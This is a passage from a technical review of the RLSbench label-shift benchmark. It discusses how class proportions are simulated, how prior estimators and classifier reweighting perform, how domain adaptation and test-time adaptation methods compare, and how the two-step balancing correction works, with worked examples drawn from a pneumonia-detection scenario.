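With 100 classes, as in CIFAR-100, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the printed formula concentrates nearly the whole target in one or two classes, so two randomly chosen target examples belong to the same class 67% of the time on average. With multiplication by 100, this happens only 3% of the time. Under the printed formula, the severity of the shift at a given $\alpha$ therefore differs greatly between a two-class and a 100-class dataset, and anyone who compares RLSbench with another benchmark has to check which convention each one uses.

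After drawing the class proportions, the program picks target examples at random within each class to match them. It picks without replacement, so the target shrinks when one class needs a large share. Suppose a target has 500 images of pneumonia and 500 of healthy lungs, and the drawn proportions are 95% pneumonia and 5% healthy. The program can keep all 500 pneumonia images but only 26 healthy ones, which reduces the target from 1,000 images to 526. If 10,000 images are split equally among 100 classes, giving one class a 70% share leaves about 143 images.

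Severe shifts come with less unlabelled data, at least when the original target is balanced. If an adaptation method does worse at $\alpha = 0.5$ than at $\alpha = 10$, the cause may be the new proportions, the smaller target, or both. The same problem affects the prior estimators, because their sampling error grows as the target gets smaller.

### Rules of evaluation

Garg and colleagues changed the class proportions only in the target, keeping the source's original proportions in every experiment. They split both the source and the target into 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. A method may use labelled training data from the source and unlabelled training data from the target.

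The experimenters use the target labels only to create the chosen proportions and to score the predictions.

The experimenters also use accuracy on held-out source data to choose hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate) and to decide when to stop training. This is realistic, since someone without target labels cannot tell which settings work best on the target. Tuning on target labels would give every method information it would not have in practice, and would most help the methods whose results depend strongly on their settings.

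A drawback of the rule is that the best setting for the first hospital's scanner and prevalence may be poor for the second's. According to the *rlsbench poster*, the accuracy gap between using source data and using target data to decide when to stop training grew as the shift in class proportions became more severe. RLSbench scores therefore reflect both a method and a realistic but imperfect way of tuning it. A low-scoring method might do better if a user could label a few hundred target examples for tuning.

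When the target is a held-out part of the source, the classes look the same in both, so the simulated shifts are pure label shift, the case in which BBSE, RLLS and MLLS have guarantees. If an estimator does well on such a target and badly on another target of the same dataset at the same $\alpha$, the change in appearance is probably the reason. Thirteen of the 56 pairs have a held-out target. With five levels of class proportions and two seeds, they produce 130 of the 560 shifts. The other 430 combine the same five levels with different data. Averages over the whole benchmark include both groups.

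Few research groups have the computing resources to train 30,000 models. In the project's repository, Garg and colleagues recommend five datasets for fast prototyping or limited resources: CIFAR-10, Entity13, Living17, VisDA and Retiring Adults. They report that these capture the main findings and the ways methods fail. They also suggest restricting the severity to "None", 1.0 and 0.3.

The paper does not use the level 0.3, so anyone comparing new results with the published ones should use 0.5 instead. The shorter list also leaves out both medical datasets and the only language dataset, so it is more suitable for finding faults in a new method early than for deciding whether the method is ready for a hospital or for moderating comments.

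### Changes in proportions that are independent of appearance

Sampling at random within a class doesn't change how that class looks in the target. At every $\alpha$, the pneumonia images are a random sample from the same collection. The experimenters can therefore vary the class proportions while holding the change in appearance fixed, although this also affects the target's size. Natural data rarely allow such a comparison, because a hospital usually has one prevalence at a time and nobody can observe the same patients and scanner at five other prevalences.

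The design also makes the two changes independent, but in practice they often have a common cause. During an outbreak, a hospital may test people with mild symptoms, so that pneumonia becomes more common and, on average, fainter on the X-ray. If mild cases stay at home instead, pneumonia can become rarer and, on average, easier to see. No value of $\alpha$ reproduces either situation, because the simulation samples images within a class without regard to severity.

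The error formula for the corrected count shows how much this can matter. For example, a classifier might have a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on the source, with the false-positive rate staying the same on every target. The prevalence is 10% in half of the targets and 50% in the other half. The true-positive rate falls to 0.7 in half of the targets, because pneumonia looks fainter there, and stays at 0.9 in the other half.

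| How the changes coincide | Average error of the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Fainter images occur equally often at both prevalences | −3.75 points |
| Fainter images occur only at 50% prevalence | −6.25 points |
| Fainter images occur only at 10% prevalence | −1.25 points |

The three rows have the same prevalences and error rates, and differ only in how these are paired. RLSbench corresponds to the first row. For a source-only classifier, an experiment with independent changes can therefore understate or overstate the average error in use, depending on how the two changes are correlated there. More seeds would not correct this, because each new draw of class proportions would also be independent of appearance.

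The draws also make some improbable changes common. In a balanced two-class task, each class is equally likely to grow, and the low levels of $\alpha$ often produce a target with almost only one class. For a disease that affects one patient in ten, a rise to three in ten is more plausible than a swing to nearly zero or nearly everybody. The low levels are useful as stress tests, but an average over the five levels does not predict accuracy at a typical new site. Each target also gets only two draws per level. With two equally common classes, there is an even chance that both draws enlarge the same class, so results for a single dataset at a single level are less reliable than averages over many targets.

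Garg and colleagues warn practitioners to treat results on any benchmark cautiously and to ask how well it represents their own application. Unlabelled target data do not fully determine what has changed, so a method that succeeds on these 56 pairs may fail on another. They hoped to add data from healthcare and self-driving cars, where class proportions and appearance are likely to change together across places and over time. They also left self-supervised methods for later work. These methods first train a network on unlabelled source and target data with an artificial task, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

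## RLSbench results: estimating class proportions and reweighting the classifier

Garg and colleagues tested three methods for estimating class proportions: RLLS, MLLS and output averaging. Output averaging had the smaller error when the proportions barely changed, while RLLS and MLLS did better when they changed a lot. Reweighting a source-only classifier with such estimates raised accuracy on the tabular and language datasets, lowered it on three image datasets and left the average over all image datasets almost unchanged.

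### Output averaging against the label shift estimators

A calculation shows why neither kind of estimator is best at every severity. In this example, a classifier trained on a balanced source has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Its calibrated output is 0.9 for a flagged image and 0.1 for any other. At the second hospital, the new scanner raises the false-positive rate to 0.2.

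| True share of pneumonia in the target | $\ell_1$ error, output averaging | $\ell_1$ error, corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 50% (as in the source) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The corrected count also represents RLLS and MLLS, because MLLS gives the same answer as BBSE when a classifier has only two output values, and RLLS is BBSE with a penalty. Output averaging is better when 43% to 68% of patients have pneumonia, and the corrected count is better outside that range. If the scanner adds one percentage point to the share of flagged images, the average output rises by 0.8 points and the corrected estimate by 1.25 points. Averaging is therefore less sensitive to the scanner, but it also responds too weakly to a real change in prevalence, and this error grows with the size of the change.

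The penalty in RLLS should reduce the method's disadvantage when the shift is small, but a penalty strong enough to remove that disadvantage would also weaken the correction needed for severe shifts.

Garg and colleagues published the estimation errors as charts, without a table of values. In their poster, the scale of the chart for vision data runs from 0 to 1.4. Half the $\ell_1$ error is the share of the target that the estimate puts in the wrong classes, which is 70% for an error of 1.4. Even an estimate that bad can be better than assuming that the class proportions haven't changed. If a source has 100 equally common classes and nearly the whole target belongs to one or two of them, that assumption gives an error close to 2.

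### Estimates from adapted classifiers

All three estimators use a classifier's outputs, and the classifier can come from a domain adaptation method. On the vision and tabular datasets, Garg and colleagues found that adapted classifiers usually gave better estimates than source-only ones. For vision, two captions in the paper are inconsistent about whether this held at $\alpha = 0.5$, the most severe level. On language data, the source-only classifier gave better estimates.

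These results fit the error formula for the corrected count, because adaptation that makes sketches easier for a network trained on photographs to recognise can bring the target's error rates closer to the source's. In CivilComments, source and target comments come from the same platform, so the error rates may already have been close. Adaptation would then have had little to improve, and it could still have made the estimates worse by aligning features across different class proportions. This explanation is an inference, since the charts show the errors of the estimates but not the classifiers' error rates.

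The language results also come from a single dataset of comments with two classes, and the methods tested differ between the kinds of data. The poster's accuracy chart for vision includes FixMatch, BN-adapt and TENT, but its charts for tabular and language data do not. Those two charts include DANN, CDANN, their importance-weighted versions and pseudo-labelling, in which a network trains on its own confident predictions for the target data. The better estimates on vision data may therefore be partly due to methods that nobody tried on the comments.

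Better estimates of the class proportions led to larger gains in accuracy from reweighting. Reweighting therefore tended to help adapted classifiers more than the source-only classifier on vision and tabular data, but helped the source-only classifier more on the comments.

### Reweighting the source-only classifier

The cleanest test of reweighting keeps the source-trained network fixed. The two accuracy columns below differ only in whether the network's output probabilities are multiplied by the estimated weights. Accuracy is the percentage of target examples classified correctly, averaged over all targets and severities of a dataset.

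| Dataset | No correction | Reweighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring Adults | 77.4 | 80.0 | +2.6 |
| CivilComments | 86.8 | 89.1 | +2.3 |
| MIMIC Readmission | 57.6 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| FMoW | 69.0 | 70.3 | +1.3 |
| VisDA | 53.4 | 52.1 | −1.3 |
| OfficeHome | 59.4 | 57.9 | −1.5 |
| DomainNet | 50.5 | 48.2 | −2.3 |
| Average of the 11 vision datasets | 68.9 | 69.0 | +0.1 |

The vision average of +0.1 points combines losses on some datasets with gains on others. FMoW, VisDA, OfficeHome and DomainNet lost a total of 3.8 points. If every dataset has equal weight in the average, the other seven (Camelyon, the two CIFAR datasets and the four subpopulation datasets) must have gained an average of about 0.7 points.

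The averages also mix pure label shift with relaxed label shift, because every dataset in the table except Retiring Adults includes held-out source data among its targets. One of DomainNet's four targets is such data. If reweighting did no harm on that target and all four count equally, it lowered the average on the other three by at least 3.1 points. The same calculation gives losses of at least 2.0 points for OfficeHome and about the same for VisDA.

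For the datasets with gains, the held-out target could make reweighting look more effective under relaxed label shift than it is. FMoW has three targets, so its average gain of 1.3 points could come entirely from a gain of 3.9 points on the held-out target, with none on the later satellite images. The gain on Retiring Adults is better evidence for reweighting under relaxed label shift, because all its targets are records from later years.

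Differences of one or two points also call for some caution. The training script in Garg and colleagues' repository lists two seeds for the source-only classifier, so the results in a dataset's row may come from many shifts but only two training runs.

### Weak classifiers and changed appearance

Reweighting lowered accuracy only on the three datasets in which the drawing style or medium changes. Accuracy on these datasets is also low, between 50% and 60%. This suggests that reweighting fails where appearance changes most and the classifier is already weak.

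The MIMIC Readmission result contradicts the idea that reweighting does harm when the classifier is weak. Source-only accuracy is 57.6%, in the same range as DomainNet's 50.5%, but DomainNet has 345 classes and MIMIC Readmission has two, so guessing would score about 50%. If the two classes are equally common, 57.6% accuracy means that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by only about 0.15. The corrected count divides every error by that difference, which makes the error nearly seven times as large. Reweighting should therefore have been most harmful here, but it raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

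The number of classes doesn't explain the results well either. Reweighting helped on FMoW, which has 62 classes, and hurt on VisDA, which has 12, even though having more classes would seem to make estimation harder. With more classes, the estimator has more error rates to measure. Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, also points out that the problem is well posed only if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, which means, among other things, that no class can look exactly like a mixture of the others. Near-violations seem more likely among hundreds of classes than among a dozen.

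Changed appearance remains the most plausible explanation. A classifier can be weak on the target because the task is difficult everywhere, or because it was good on the source and the images then changed. Hospital readmission is presumably hard to predict in any year, so a classifier may make about as many mistakes in the target as in the source, and the source error rates still describe its performance. But when a network that recognises photographs fails on sketches, the source error rates that the correction relies on no longer apply.

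This is an inference from seven datasets, made after seeing the results, and nobody has measured how much appearance changes in each of them. Judgements by eye can differ. Garg and colleagues call the new collection of CIFAR-10 images benign compared with most other changes in their vision datasets. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) suggests, from visual inspection, that a similar collection, CIFAR-10.1, may differ too much from CIFAR-10 for a small $\epsilon$. That paper instead alters test images artificially in its own relaxed label shift experiments to control the size of the change. Using this method on one dataset with fixed class proportions would test the explanation directly.

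The gain on MIMIC is also small compared with what good estimates could achieve. Suppose the original target has two equally common classes, and a rule labels every example with whichever class is more common after the Dirichlet draw. The printed formula gives this rule an average accuracy of about 71% over RLSbench's five severities, or about 66% if $\alpha$ is first multiplied by the number of classes. A reweighted classifier with exact probabilities for the target would do at least as well as the rule, but the reweighted classifier for MIMIC reached 59.0%. The two draws per level may have been milder than average, but hardly mild enough to explain the whole difference. Either the estimated proportions or the classifier's probabilities must have been quite inaccurate.

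### Reweighting adapted classifiers

On the same MIMIC shifts, reweighting lowered DANN's accuracy from 56.4% to 55.1%. The source-only classifier gained 1.4 points on the same records and class proportions, so the change in appearance cannot by itself explain DANN's loss. DANN's feature alignment may be the cause, because it can mix up the classes when their proportions differ and so change the error rates on the target. However, a loss of 1.3 points on one dataset is weak evidence for this.

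The loss was unusual for DANN. Across the benchmark, Garg and colleagues found that reweighting usually improved DANN, CDANN, FixMatch and pseudo-labelling significantly at $\alpha = 3$, 1 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 10$ or with no simulated shift, reweighting made no significant difference to these methods.

BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student also gained accuracy when the proportions changed a lot, but could lose a little when they hardly changed. If the source and target proportions are equal, the correct weight for every class is 1, so any other estimate can only reduce accuracy.

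The harm is small because reweighting then changes the prediction only for borderline cases. Suppose half the patients in both hospitals have pneumonia, but the estimate for the second is 56%. The cutoff moves from 0.50 to 0.44, so the classifier now flags patients with outputs between the two. Each of them is at most slightly more likely to be healthy than ill, so flagging them adds few errors on average. Leaving out a needed correction does much more harm. If 90% of the second hospital's patients are ill, a patient with an output of 0.40 has an 86% chance of pneumonia, but the uncorrected classifier still labels that patient healthy.

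These three methods adapt in ways that may make small estimation errors more likely. In the code by Garg and colleagues, BN-adapt runs the target images through the network, which updates the averages in its normalisation layers. Source images that are later run through the network are normalised with averages that do not fit them, so the error rates on source images can be a poor guide to those on the target. TENT makes predictions more confident, which can spoil the calibration that MLLS and output averaging need. Noisy Student trains on labels from an earlier network and can reproduce that network's mistakes.

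Garg and colleagues found that reweighting did not harm BN-adapt, TENT or Noisy Student on the datasets with milder changes in appearance, which they name as the subpopulation datasets, Camelyon and the new collection of CIFAR-10 images. This held even when class proportions shifted little or not at all. It supports the view that changes in appearance, more than a weak classifier, make reweighting risky, although this evidence depends on the same informal ranking of the datasets.

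### Averages over five severities

An average over severities gives equal weight to shifts that need a correction and shifts that do not. If reweighting made no difference on Retiring Adults at the two mildest levels, the average gain of 2.6 points implies an average gain of 4.3 points at the other three.

The negative averages are harder to interpret. On OfficeHome, reweighting could have lost 1.5 points at every level, or it could have lost 6 points at the two mildest levels and gained 1.5 at the other three. Both give the same average, but reweighting would help under large shifts only in the second case. The average gain of 0.1 points on vision data is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a loss of 3 points at the two mildest levels and a gain of 2.2 at the others.

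The results at the mildest levels of shift matter most for a hospital whose prevalence rarely changes by more than a few percentage points. At those levels, output averaging or no correction at all is the safer choice. The results at the severe levels matter more for a service that expects outbreaks.

The published charts show results by severity, but small effects are hard to read from them. In the poster by Garg and colleagues, the vertical axis for relative accuracy is logarithmic on both sides of zero, so the step from 1 to 10 points takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. The paper's only table by severity covers OfficeHome and leaves out reweighting. Garg and colleagues say in the repository's introduction that they are releasing their logs and models, but in June 2025 the repository contained no results files and its settings excluded the log folders.

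Finding the shift severity at which reweighting starts to help on a particular dataset therefore requires repeating the experiment. This takes fairly little compute for the source-only classifier, which doesn't need to be retrained for each shift.

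## RLSbench results: which adaptation methods held up

At the most severe shift in class proportions, most adaptation methods in RLSbench were less accurate than the source-only classifier. Garg and colleagues therefore tested a correction that works with most of these methods, which involves training on class-balanced data and then reweighting the finished classifier. It usually helped when class proportions changed a lot. With the correction, FixMatch had the highest average accuracy on images and CDANN had the highest on tabular data. On FMoW's satellite images, however, no method beat a reweighted source-only classifier.

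### Domain alignment

DANN trains a discriminator, a small network that predicts from an image's features whether the image comes from the source or the target. At the same time it trains the main network to make those predictions fail. If $g$ computes the features, $h$ classifies them and $d$ is the discriminator, the objective is

$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \max_{d}\ \big[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(h,g) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}(d,g)\,\big],$$

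where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's loss on source images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}$ is the discriminator's loss and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

Suppose half of the source images and 10% of the target images show pneumonia, and the scanner has not changed. A discriminator that labels every pneumonia image "source" and every healthy one "target" is right 70% of the time. The main network can lower this accuracy to 50% while still classifying the source correctly only by giving some healthy target images the features of pneumonia. The lower bounds on alignment predict these errors.

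CDANN combines the features with the predicted class probabilities before passing them to the discriminator, in order to match pneumonia with pneumonia and healthy with healthy. But the predicted class also shows how common each class is, so the discriminator can still reach 70% accuracy.

The importance-weighted versions, IW-DANN and IW-CDANN, weight the source examples by class. In this example the correct weights are $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for pneumonia and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for healthy. The weighted source then has 10% pneumonia, like the target, and the discriminator's simple rule is right only half the time. The methods estimate these weights during training as BBSE does, from the network's confusion matrix on the source and its predictions on the target. If a new scanner changes the error rates, the estimated weights are wrong.

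### Self-training

FixMatch makes two altered copies of each target image, one with a small change such as a flip, $a(x)$, and one with heavy distortion, $A(x)$. The predicted class for the first copy, $\hat y$, becomes the training label for the second, provided that its probability reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_y f_y\big(a(x_i)\big) \ge \tau\Big]\,\Big(-\log f_{\hat y_i}\big(A(x_i)\big)\Big).$$

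When class proportions change, the threshold can let through more wrong labels than its value suggests. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the network's probabilities are correct for a population in which half the patients are ill. If only 10% of the target patients are ill, an image given a 0.95 probability of pneumonia has a 68% chance of showing it, so about a third of such labels are wrong. An image given a 0.95 probability of being healthy is healthy more than 99% of the time. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) connects this problem to expectation maximisation. Without the threshold and the altered copies, FixMatch's loss on unlabelled data is the one that expectation maximisation would use if the labelled and unlabelled data had the same, uniform class proportions.

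Noisy Student trains a teacher network on the source data and uses it to label the target data. It then trains a student network on both sets, with added noise such as distorted images. The student can become the teacher for another round. Unlike FixMatch, which updates its labels throughout training, Noisy Student keeps one teacher's labels for a whole round. If the teacher's predictions lean towards the source's class proportions, the student trains on the resulting wrong labels until the next round.

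SENTRY makes several randomly altered copies of each target image and checks whether the network assigns most of them the same class as the original. If it does, training makes the network more confident about that image, and otherwise less confident. SENTRY also balances the source classes and the predicted target classes. Its weakness is that all the predictions come from one network and can share the same error. A network that saw many pneumonia images in training may call an ambiguous healthy image pneumonia and give every copy the same wrong label. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that the images SENTRY treats as unreliable come disproportionately from certain classes, because some classes shift more than others.

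### Test-time adaptation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean $\mu$ from each feature $z$ and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z \mapsto \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \delta.$$

BN-adapt replaces the source values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with values computed from the target data. If a new scanner raises a feature by the same amount for every patient, subtracting the new mean removes the change. But the mean also depends on the class proportions.

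For example, suppose a feature averages 1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy lungs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the network flags everything above zero. In a balanced source, the overall mean is 0 and the false-positive rate is 16%. In a target with 10% pneumonia, the mean is −0.8. BN-adapt subtracts this mean, which raises every value by 0.8 and the false-positive rate to 42%, even if the scanner is the same. If the scanner is new, BN-adapt removes its effect but still adds the error of 0.8. BN-adapt is therefore an improvement if the new scanner raises the feature by 1, but doing nothing is better if it raises the feature by 0.5.

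Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, analysed a four-class version of this problem and proved that examples of the most common class are the most likely to be misclassified, usually as a similar class. They found the same pattern in a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 data and tested on corrupted images with skewed class proportions. The network confused aeroplanes with ships and cats with dogs, and its errors were similar across corruptions. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, making up about 40% of the ten-class target data, BN-adapt was less accurate than the unadapted network.

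TENT starts with the same target statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\delta$ by gradient descent to lower the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_y f_y(x)\log f_y(x),$$

which makes the network more confident. If skewed statistics have turned healthy images into predicted pneumonia cases, TENT can strengthen those errors. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, identified batch normalisation as a major cause of such failures. Networks with normalisation layers that do not depend on the batch adapted more stably, but they sometimes ended up assigning every image to one class. Niu and colleagues studied streams of data in which the class mix changes over time, whereas each RLSbench target has fixed proportions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still lists unreliable self-supervision as a weakness of methods that, like TENT, adapt an off-the-shelf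 model without preparing for it during training.

### The two-step correction

In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the procedure of Garg and colleagues samples source examples so that every class is equally frequent. It then uses the current network to predict a class for each target example and samples target examples so that the predicted classes are equally frequent too, a step called pseudo-balanced resampling. The adaptation method trains on the two balanced samples. After training, the procedure estimates the target's real class proportions with a prior estimator such as BBSE or MLLS and uses them to reweight the classifier.

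The balance is only approximate, because it depends on predicted classes. The table shows what happens to a target with 10% pneumonia.

| True-positive / false-positive rate | Pneumonia after resampling | Wrong predicted labels before resampling | Wrong predicted labels after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 46% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 13% | 30% | 42% |

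Resampling nearly balances the target when the classifier is good, but when the classifier is poor, it barely changes the proportions and repeats many wrong labels. DANN does not use target labels, so resampling affects it only through the class proportions. In the middle row, the accuracy its discriminator can reach from class proportions alone falls from 70% to 62%. For self-training methods, resampling evens out the classes but also increases the share of wrong labels, although FixMatch's threshold filters out some of them.

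BN-adapt benefits more directly. In the single-feature example, resampling the target according to the original network's predictions moves the target's mean from −0.8 to −0.23 and lowers the false-positive rate after adaptation from 42% to 22%.

The second step is necessary because balanced training fits the classifier to a population where every class is equally common. Reweighting adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match the real class proportions.

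### Average gains on images

Averaged over the 11 vision datasets and all severities, the correction raised the accuracy of four of the five methods below.

| Method | No correction | Both steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | +0.7 |
| CDANN | 71.4 | 72.3 | +0.9 |
| TENT | 69.7 | 71.1 | +1.4 |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 | 70.9 | +1.2 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | −0.1 |

The choice of method mattered more than the correction. FixMatch without the correction scored 4.5 points above the source-only classifier's 68.9%, and the correction added less than one point.

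These gains look small next to those in the abstract of the published paper, where Garg and colleagues report improvements "often by 2–10%" under large shifts in class proportions and changes of less than half a point when the proportions stay the same. But the gains here are averages over all five levels of shift, including the mildest. If the correction made no difference at the two mildest levels, TENT's average gain of 1.4 points would mean an average of 2.3 points across the other three. If the whole gain came at the most severe level, it would be 7 points there. The same calculations for FixMatch give 1.2 and 3.5 points.

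The range of gains in the abstract fits large shifts on particular datasets, while a typical gain over all shifts is about one point. For FixMatch and CDANN, the gain averages less than 2 points even over the three larger shifts, unless the correction did more harm at the mildest shift levels than the abstract suggests.

Averaged over the vision datasets, FixMatch gained as much from reweighting alone as from reweighting and pseudo-balanced resampling together, although Garg and colleagues found that resampling often helped every type of method. The two steps may partly correct the same errors, or the extra wrong labels may offset the benefit of more even classes. Someone with a trained FixMatch model can reweight it without retraining it.

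Noisy Student's change of −0.1 may combine gains at severe shifts with losses at mild ones.

### Datasets and data types with different winners

On FMoW, the two steps together lowered CDANN's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.2%. The reweighted source-only classifier had the best result on the dataset, 70.3%. If all 11 datasets are weighted equally, CDANN gained an average of about 1.5 points on the other ten.

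Poor predicted labels may explain the loss. CDANN misclassified about 39% of the target images, and resampling repeats the images in any class that the network rarely predicts, even if those predictions are wrong. With 62 classes, a few wrong predictions can make up much of a small class. Another possible cause is that balancing the source can repeat the same few images of a rare class many times. The published averages do not separate these possibilities.

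The opposite happened on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images, where using both steps raised BN-adapt from 85.7% to 89.3%. This fits the analysis of normalisation statistics, because Camelyon has only two classes and the most severe Dirichlet draws often put almost all of the target data in one of them. The network also classified most Camelyon images correctly, which makes pseudo-balancing more accurate than on FMoW.

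In the poster by Garg and colleagues, CDANN with both correction steps had the highest average on tabular data, followed by the reweighted source-only classifier. Without correction, DANN, CDANN and their importance-weighted versions all had lower averages than the source-only classifier. These averages cover only two datasets.

The language result comes from CivilComments alone. The paper's text and the poster rank the reweighted source-only classifier first, but the paper's table of average accuracies puts pseudo-labelling slightly higher. Either way, adaptation had little or no advantage over reweighting. Among the uncorrected methods on the poster, only DANN had a lower average than the plain source-only classifier.

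### Methods designed for relaxed label shift

Garg and colleagues found that older methods with the two-step correction usually did better than IW-DANN, IW-CDANN and SENTRY, which were meant to handle changes in both proportions and appearance. In the poster's averages, importance weighting improved DANN or CDANN in five of six comparisons across vision, tabular and language data, with DANN on images the exception. But ordinary DANN or CDANN with both steps beat its importance-weighted version in all six.

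Importance weights often have little effect when a model is flexible enough to fit the source data under almost any weighting. *SKADA-Bench* (2024), a separate benchmark of adaptation methods on several kinds of data, found a similar pattern for methods that weight source examples by how typical they are of the target, rather than by class as IW-DANN does. These methods helped little with a flexible classifier, even under the kind of shift they were designed for, but clearly beat source-only training with a linear one. On real data they often stayed close to the source-only baseline, probably because the targets contained kinds of input that the source lacked, which no weighting of source examples can supply.

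SENTRY was the second least accurate adaptation method on images, after CORAL, which matches the correlations between features in source and target data. It beat a source-only classifier trained on unaltered images, but not one trained on randomly altered images (data augmentation). Comparing SENTRY only with the weaker baseline would have shown a gain.

SENTRY's low rank also depends on the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, so it is less certain than the ranks of methods whose results do not depend on this setting. In an appendix, Garg and colleagues rerun SENTRY on OfficeHome with a different batch size.

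Sun and colleagues report a very different result for SENTRY. On a version of OfficeHome where the most common classes in the source are the rarest in the target, SENTRY reached 65.3%, compared with 54.4% for the source-only classifier and 56.9% for DANN. On a 40-class part of DomainNet, it reached 81.4%, compared with 66.8% for the source-only classifier.

These results do not directly contradict RLSbench, because Sun and colleagues average the accuracy of each class instead of weighting all target examples equally. If 10% of people have a disease, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 90% but an average per-class accuracy of 50%. Averaging by class favours methods that treat every class as equally common, as SENTRY's balanced training does, and can penalise a classifier for using the true target proportions. In the OfficeHome test, the source data were also skewed.

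### Stopping without target labels

Training a network for longer can improve its accuracy on the source while making it worse on the target. Garg and colleagues compared models saved at their highest held-out source accuracy with models saved at their highest target accuracy. The latter were more accurate on the target by about 2 points on vision datasets and about 8 points on tabular datasets.

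On images, this drop is larger than any average gain from the two-step correction. On the tabular datasets, it is four times the average 2-point gain from reweighting the source-only classifier. If one research group uses target labels to decide when to stop training and another uses source data, the first group's weak method could therefore look better than the second group's strong one.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which first appeared at a conference in 2019, argues that no theory guarantees that source accuracy predicts target accuracy. It also questions labelling some target examples to choose a model, since training on those labels often gives better results. A small labelled set also gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. With 300 labelled images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, although the error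 is smaller for the difference between two models tested on the same images.

### Challenges to pseudo-balancing and alternatives

Nobody appears to have repeated the full benchmark. Later studies have instead tested some of its ideas with other datasets and methods.

The most direct challenge to pseudo-balancing comes from Sun and colleagues, who added it to their own method on OfficeHome and found that per-class accuracy fell by about 1%. They argue that drawing some images too often harms the features the network learns. Their method already adjusts predicted labels for the estimated class proportions, so resampling may have had little left to correct, as with FixMatch after reweighting. They used a single random seed and do not report the drop for each source–target pair, so the result justifies testing pseudo-balancing on new data but not abandoning it.

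Their alternative changes labels only for uncertain images. It multiplies the probability of each class by

$$\frac{1}{1.5 + e^{-\sqrt{\hat p_t(y)/p_s(y)}}},$$

which always lies between 0.4 and 0.67. However large the estimated shift, one class can gain at most a factor of 1.67 over another, so the method cannot overturn a confident prediction. Ordinary reweighting has no such limit. In their test on clip art and product pictures, adding this adjustment raised per-class accuracy from 66.6% to 69.0%.

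Jang and Chung correct BN-adapt without resampling the target. Before deployment, they draw batches of labelled source images with many different class proportions, again from a Dirichlet distribution, and train a small extra network to correct the resulting confusion between classes. This raised BN-adapt's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 5.7 points when the most common class was 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and by 18.1 points when it was 100 times as frequent. The method needs the labelled source data, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have.

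Their experiments also point to a problem with the reweighting step. As the share of one of the ten classes in a batch rose to 69%, BN-adapt's average prediction moved away from equal proportions, as it should. Above 85%, it moved back towards equal proportions, while accuracy kept falling. Averaging such a classifier's outputs would therefore understate the most extreme shifts. Jang and Chung's correction also uses the network's average confidence, which kept falling as the imbalance grew and so distinguished an extreme shift from no shift.

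## Other image benchmarks that change class balance and style together

Before RLSbench, three research groups tested classifiers on images whose class proportions and style both changed, and each reported large gains for its own method. Garg and colleagues later found that two of these methods, importance-weighted alignment and SENTRY, usually did worse than older methods combined with the two-step correction. Differences in scoring, baselines and the use of target labels explain much of the disagreement.

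### Opposite imbalances in source and target

*Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Tan, Peng and Saenko, 2019) builds 22 tasks from six image datasets. In ten of them, the source and target have opposite artificial imbalances. In the four digit tasks, 0 is the most common class in the target and 9 the rarest, and the source reverses this order. The six Office-Home tasks use the same scheme for everyday objects, with the classes ordered alphabetically. The other 12 tasks use 40 classes from DomainNet, whose photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art already differ in class proportions, so the paper keeps those proportions. Each task has only one pair of class proportions, whereas RLSbench draws several for each target.

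Methods that align features work poorly when the source and target have opposite class imbalances. If 90% of the source images and 10% of the target images show pneumonia, perfect alignment forces the source and target errors to sum to at least 0.8. Sampling the source classes equally lowers this minimum to 0.4.

This balanced sampling is also part of the two-step correction in RLSbench. On the shift from USPS to MNIST, it raised DANN's accuracy from 42.8% to 77.3% and that of MCD, another alignment method, from 20.2% to 77.2%. The source-only classifier gained only four points. But on the shift from clip art to photographs in Office-Home, balanced sampling lowered MCD's accuracy from 49.6% to 41.4%.

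Tan and colleagues compared ten existing methods with their own method, COAL. Five of the ten align features, three are for targets that share only some of the source's classes, one (BBSE) corrects only for class proportions, and one is the relaxed alignment of Wu and colleagues. At least the source-only classifier, MCD, DANN and COAL use balanced source sampling in the results below. The scores are per-class accuracies, which give every class equal weight.

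| Per-class accuracy (%) | Digits | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 74.8 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| BBSE | 72.1 | 44.3 | 55.3 |
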